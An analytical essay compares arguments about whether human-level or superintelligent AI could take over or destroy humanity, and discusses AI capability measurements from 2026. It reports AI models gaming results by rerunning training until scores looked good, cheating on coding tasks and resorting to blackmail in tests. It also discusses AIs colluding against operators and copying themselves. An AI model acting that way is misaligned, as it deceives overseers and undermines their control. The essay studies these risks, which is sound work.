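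Their definition of "extremely powerful" connects this to weak assumptions. It requires the kind of capabilities needed to threaten humanity's survival, but no particular level of intelligence. When they answer people who think superintelligence is impossible or incoherent, they too appeal to supernumerosity, describing millions of human-level AIs that control large parts of the economy and weapons systems. This makes it easier to believe that extremely powerful AI will exist, but the AIs in the example are powerful mostly because of what people have put them in charge of.

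The lower bar makes the other premise harder to defend. Cappelen and colleagues argue that people could not keep AIs under control, partly on the grounds that arbitrarily powerful systems need arbitrarily reliable safety measures and that old measures may fail as AI improves. An AI that stays at a human level doesn't need ever more reliable safety measures. A reader could therefore accept that powerful AI will arrive because human-level AI counts as powerful, and then accept that control will fail because of an argument about much stronger AI.

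Their own method shows the trade. These numbers, again, are only illustrative:

| Chance that each safeguard works | Bar set at superintelligence | Bar set at many human-level AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific barriers | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| A ban | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Harmless goals | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Detection and shutdown | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Chance that all four fail | 0.144 | 0.108 |

Lowering the bar for what counts as powerful AI raises the chance that it arrives from 32% to 72%, but cuts the chance that such AI destroys humanity from 45% to 15%. The two changes nearly cancel out. With different numbers the overall risk could go up, but the lower bar doesn't guarantee this.

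Cappelen and colleagues have another argument about control that applies to AI of any ability. They are concerned with survival over a few thousand years, long enough for small risks to add up. If safeguards have an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of failing disastrously each year, the chance of at least one failure is about 10% over a century and 63% over a thousand years. This is a fair point against anyone who expects to guard dangerous AIs forever. The risk is much less alarming over the next few decades, and the argument gives little support to Karnofsky, who worries about rapid change.

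They also mention a "multipolar" survival story, in which misaligned AIs fail to destroy humanity because they are locked in stable conflict with one another. They treat this as an unusual case and doubt that the balance would last. It would be unusual if there were one dominant superintelligence, but it might be normal if there were hundreds of millions of human-level AIs built by competing companies and governments.

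Cappelen and colleagues expect AIs to have dangerous goals partly because companies will want AI workers that promote the company's success. Since companies are often in conflict, they expect these AIs to favour some people at the expense of others. But AIs built to help rival firms would also have reason to oppose each other, so this argument for harmful goals is also a reason to doubt that AIs will act together.

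Even if both premises hold, the conclusion is different from the one Karnofsky needs. Cappelen and colleagues count extinction, near-extinction and a severe loss of human autonomy as destruction, but not takeovers in which AIs hold political power and people keep a good deal of personal freedom. Human-level AIs that depend on people to run power stations might well prefer that kind of takeover, so evidence that they could take over is not necessarily evidence that they would kill everyone.

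### The charge of motte-and-bailey

A critic could call this way of arguing a motte-and-bailey. An advocate asks a sceptic to set superintelligence aside and agree that hundreds of millions of human-level AIs could beat humanity if they all tried. The sceptic accepts this modest claim. The advocate then asks the sceptic to accept that building superintelligence will almost certainly kill everyone. When the sceptic objects, the advocate returns to the argument about human-level AIs and asks which part of it was wrong.

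The sceptic's concessions don't support the new claim of near-certain extinction. In the example with made-up numbers, they accepted a risk of about one in ten if AIs want control. The new claim requires AIs that almost certainly want control, almost certainly get it, and then kill people instead of ruling them. The argument shifts in the same way, on a smaller scale, when someone suggests that people could unplug human-level AIs and is told that a superintelligence would have made backups.

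*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar charge about AI's goals. It concerns the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's name for the claim that a high level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. The post separates three versions. The motte is that a very intelligent AI with unfriendly goals is possible in theory. The bolder "inner bailey" is that there is a substantial chance of such an AI. The "outer bailey" is that intelligence and goals have almost nothing to do with each other, so a friendly AI is extremely unlikely. The best-known papers argue mainly for the motte, and the post objects that people then treat friendly AI as unlikely.

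The writer tried to measure the confusion with two small polls. In one, 14 of 16 people chose the answer that there is little or no relationship between intelligence and goals. In the other, which used different wording, 10 of 13 chose answers about what is theoretically possible. Polls this small and this sensitive to wording can't establish how common the mistake is, but they suggest that people who know the term have no settled idea of how strong a claim it refers to.

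The post doesn't accuse anyone of intending to mislead, which makes the charge more plausible, because careless wording is enough to turn "could" into "probably will" and then "almost certainly will". Claims about ability can shift in the same way, from human-level AIs that could win, to AIs that have a substantial chance of winning, to AIs that people have no hope of resisting.

### Two meanings of intelligence

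Sometimes the change is hidden in a single word. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, set out the standard argument as two premises and a conclusion:

1. AI could realistically become superintelligent, and people would then be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

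They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means different things in each. The premise about control uses a general notion of intelligence, like a person's but greater. The premise about goals uses an instrumental one, skill at finding ways to reach a goal that someone has supplied. Because the meaning changes, the conclusion does not follow.

Müller and Cannon then try to repair the argument by using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout, and they don't think it can be done. People can reflect on their goals, so someone brought up to believe that counting grains of sand is the purpose of life might reconsider and stop. Müller and Cannon see no reason why a generally intelligent AI couldn't do the same, which makes the premise about goals doubtful. A purely instrumental AI might keep its goal, but then the premise about control is doubtful. Some programs play chess or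 Go far better than any person but have no information about anything outside the board, and Müller and Cannon ask how such a program would begin to consider anything else.

Häggström (2021) replied in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. This seems right for an AI with broad skills. Müller and Cannon themselves quote a definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals "in a wide range of environments". An AI could write software, run a business and deceive an auditor without asking whether its goal was worthwhile. Other readers pointed out that reflection has not led people to the same goals, and that human goals have included genocide.

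One reader also objected that the premise about control is too strong. Many people who worry about superintelligence believe only that it could escape control, or that the chance of this is unacceptably high. That claim is much easier to defend but supports a weaker conclusion.

Karnofsky's argument mostly avoids the problem because he defines human-level AI purely instrumentally, by the work it can do. Müller and Cannon allow that instrumental AI could do "very significant damage" without superintelligence. Their distinction is a bigger problem for the claim that AIs would coordinate. If the AIs reflect on their goals as people do, they will probably reach different conclusions, and some may warn the humans. If they never reflect, they won't have second thoughts, but they will act together only if their developers happened to give them compatible goals.

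### No standard argument

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that there is "no standard argument to respond to" and no text that unites the people who worry about AI. They chose to reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* because it came closest to a definitive statement. The three have a stake in the debate because they founded Mechanize, and the company's critics tell them their work will destroy the world.

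Their complaint describes a real difficulty for sceptics. Someone who refutes a scenario involving nanotechnology may hear that it was only an example. If they then doubt superintelligence, they may hear that human-level AIs would be enough. If they explain how people could control human-level AIs, they may hear that such AIs would soon improve themselves. Each reply may be correct, but together they leave the sceptic with no way to know what evidence would count against the danger.

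Barnett and colleagues call Yudkowsky and Soares's theory unfalsifiable for a related reason. If a theory makes predictions only about superintelligent AIs, nobody can test it before those AIs exist. Yudkowsky and Soares do offer evidence from existing models, including AIs that cheated on coding tasks or resorted to blackmail in tests. Barnett and colleagues answer that these faults are recognisably human, and therefore poor evidence for the alien motives the book predicts.

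An argument about human-level AIs does better by this standard because it concerns systems much closer to existing ones. Researchers can test whether copies of a model will cooperate against their operators without any of them revealing the plot, and whether an AI can earn money or copy itself without permission. If AIs repeatedly failed at these things as their abilities approached a human level, that would seriously weaken Karnofsky's argument.

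Barnett and colleagues also object to a sharp line between AI that is too weak to resist control and AI that is certain to win. They give Microsoft as an example of something in between, since nobody could easily switch it off but it couldn't take over the world either. They expect AIs to pass through the same middle range, where people can observe problems and correct them.

Karnofsky's AIs belong in this middle range, so the two sides disagree directly about how safe it is. The comparison with Microsoft is reassuring about the AIs' power, but less so about their motives. Microsoft's staff have families and fear prison, and most would refuse to help overthrow the government. A company's AIs might have no such reasons to refuse, and they could far outnumber Microsoft's staff. Still, if power comes in degrees, people may get several chances to notice that something is wrong, which counts against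 the claim that extinction is nearly certain.

### Different authors and separate routes

One reply to the charge of motte-and-bailey is that different people believe different things. Karnofsky argued that AIs could defeat humanity, not that they almost certainly would. Yudkowsky and Soares claim near-certainty, but they base that claim on superintelligence. Neither side is retreating when it states its own view. This reply defends a writer who makes only the modest claim, but not the whole movement, because Shackel's original account allows one group of believers to protect another.

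Some writers started from weak assumptions rather than retreating to them. A central theme of *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), published two years before Karnofsky's post, is that AI could threaten humanity's existence without being human-level, general or superintelligent. This assumption is even weaker than his.

A second reply is that several arguments can support the same conclusion, so someone who switches from one to another may be reasoning properly. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reviews warnings about AI-assisted biological and chemical attacks, a gradual loss of human influence over politics and the economy, and loss of control over AIs more intelligent than people. Showing that one of these is unlikely leaves the others about as likely as before.

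How much the routes add depends on whether they share a premise. Suppose there are three routes, each with a 5% chance of leading to disaster. If they are independent, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%

Now suppose that all three work only if AIs have dangerous goals, which has a 20% chance, and that each then has a 25% chance of succeeding. Each route still has a 5% chance overall, but the combined chance is

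0.2 × (1 − 0.75³) ≈ 12%

The second total cannot exceed 20%, however many routes someone adds. Most takeover stories share a premise of this kind, namely that AIs will want control. A story in which a terrorist uses AI to make a virus doesn't depend on that premise, so it adds more to the total than another story about a rebellious AI would.

The routes also have to lead to the same outcome. Evidence for a gradual loss of influence, a pandemic that kills half of humanity or the sudden death of everyone is not evidence for the other two. Someone who lists them together can reasonably conclude that AI is dangerous, but not that extinction is nearly certain.

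### What counts as weak in 2026

In 2022 it seemed cautious to assume that AI would only reach human level. By the end of 2026, existing AI fit part of that assumption but still fell short of other parts.

The part that has come true concerns work that a computer can check. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report METR's latest measurements of how long a task AI can complete in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person, and a model's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR's original chart showed task lengths doubling every four months, or increasing eightfold in a year. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks and showed that some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue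 on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The trend in time horizons is more certain than their exact length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the human times behind METR's figures, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A systematic error in the human times could put the horizons off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If horizons double every four months, that error would shift the date at which AI reaches any given horizon by only about five months.

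A larger doubt is whether the tasks resemble ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared projections from METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the projected length was 33 times what OpenAI found in practice and 41 times what Google found. Naam also reports that the gap is growing.

AI is weaker still where success is a matter of judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The case studies in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* also suggest that agents make progress on research tasks with easily checked results, but not yet on open-ended research.

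*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a more demanding test by Epoch AI. Researchers had recently invented a training method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Epoch AI asked two models that had never seen this method to invent something that would improve on an existing baseline, and gave each 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. The better of the two, GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human method's gain after Epoch AI adjusted for how much the model's solution slowed training. It seems to have copied older ideas. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Newer models still did not match the human method, though it was probably in their training data.

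Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a good score, and their records show they knew this would inflate the result. Owen and Bye can't tell how much of this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence. It suggests that AIs will mislead people about their work without being asked, which could help a takeover. But people caught these models by checking, and AIs that exaggerate their success would also be unreliable partners for each other in a plot.

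A takeover would require skills in which AI still fell short in late 2026. The AIs would have to choose among vague plans, predict how people would react, and wait months to find out whether they were right, with no program to check their answers. Karnofsky's "weak" assumption included the ability to do all of this, so in these skills it still went beyond the AI that existed four years later, even though AI had by then far surpassed human level in mathematics.

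Leaving out recursive self-improvement also no longer means what it did in 2022, when it was a concession to widespread doubts. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded in November 2026 that AI abilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR thought that AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase, and it saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it was open to more than one interpretation.

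Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took the findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence. A doubling of speed rules out the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would stop AI labour from helping at all, but the shortage could still become a serious limit later. Thorstad's point about diminishing returns could still be right in this form, though it has less support than when he made it.

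Someone who argues in 2026 from the assumption of human-level AI therefore has to explain why they chose that level. The assumption is still legitimate for a lower bound, because a lower bound doesn't have to be a likely future. It is harder to defend as a forecast than it was in 2022, because AI that matched people at everything would already surpass them at many things and would probably be helping to build its successor.

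### The cases compared

The arguments are strongest when they conclude only that AI could take over. They get weaker the closer they come to concluding that it will, and weaker still when they add that everyone will die.

| Case | Ability assumed | What the author expects | Conclusion drawn | Do the premises support it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's argument from numbers | Human-level AIs, in hundreds of millions or more | AI may become much more capable, and quickly | AIs could defeat humanity if they tried together | Yes, if they can coordinate and get hold of weapons. The argument gives no probability |
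| Nintil's robot company | A superhuman mind like a very fast company, without nanotechnology or runaway self-improvement | Better defences can change the odds | AI could be a grave danger without exotic technology | Partly. The AI needs human help or a good number of robots |
| Yudkowsky's nanotechnology example | Superintelligence | The same, with methods people can't foresee | Everyone dies | Only for someone who already accepts superintelligence and hostile goals. The lower bound concerns the AI's methods |
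| The 2023 essay without nanotechnology | A vastly superhuman strategist using fairly ordinary robots and weapons | Such an AI will exist soon | AI could wipe out humanity, perhaps over twenty years | Yes for someone who doubts only nanotechnology; no for someone who doubts superintelligence |
| Yudkowsky and Soares's story of Sable | An AI that begins somewhat above human level after a sudden jump | Superintelligence that kills everyone | Extinction is nearly certain | The story supports a possibility. Near-certainty needs the rest of the book's argument |
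| The AI in Context video | A scaled-up version of current language models | The makers don't present their changes as criticism of the book | AI of this kind might be enough for a dangerous situation | Yes, because the conclusion is modest, though the cooperation of separate copies needs explaining |
| *Takeover Not Required* | AI good enough to run much of the economy | Superintelligence | People will hand over control willingly | Largely, as regards dependence on AI; much less for the forecast that nobody would switch it off |
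| Cappelen and colleagues on survival | Whatever is enough to threaten survival, possibly millions of human-level AIs | A significant chance of destruction | Strong optimism about survival is unreasonable | Partly. The case against human control relies on AI that keeps improving or on very long periods |
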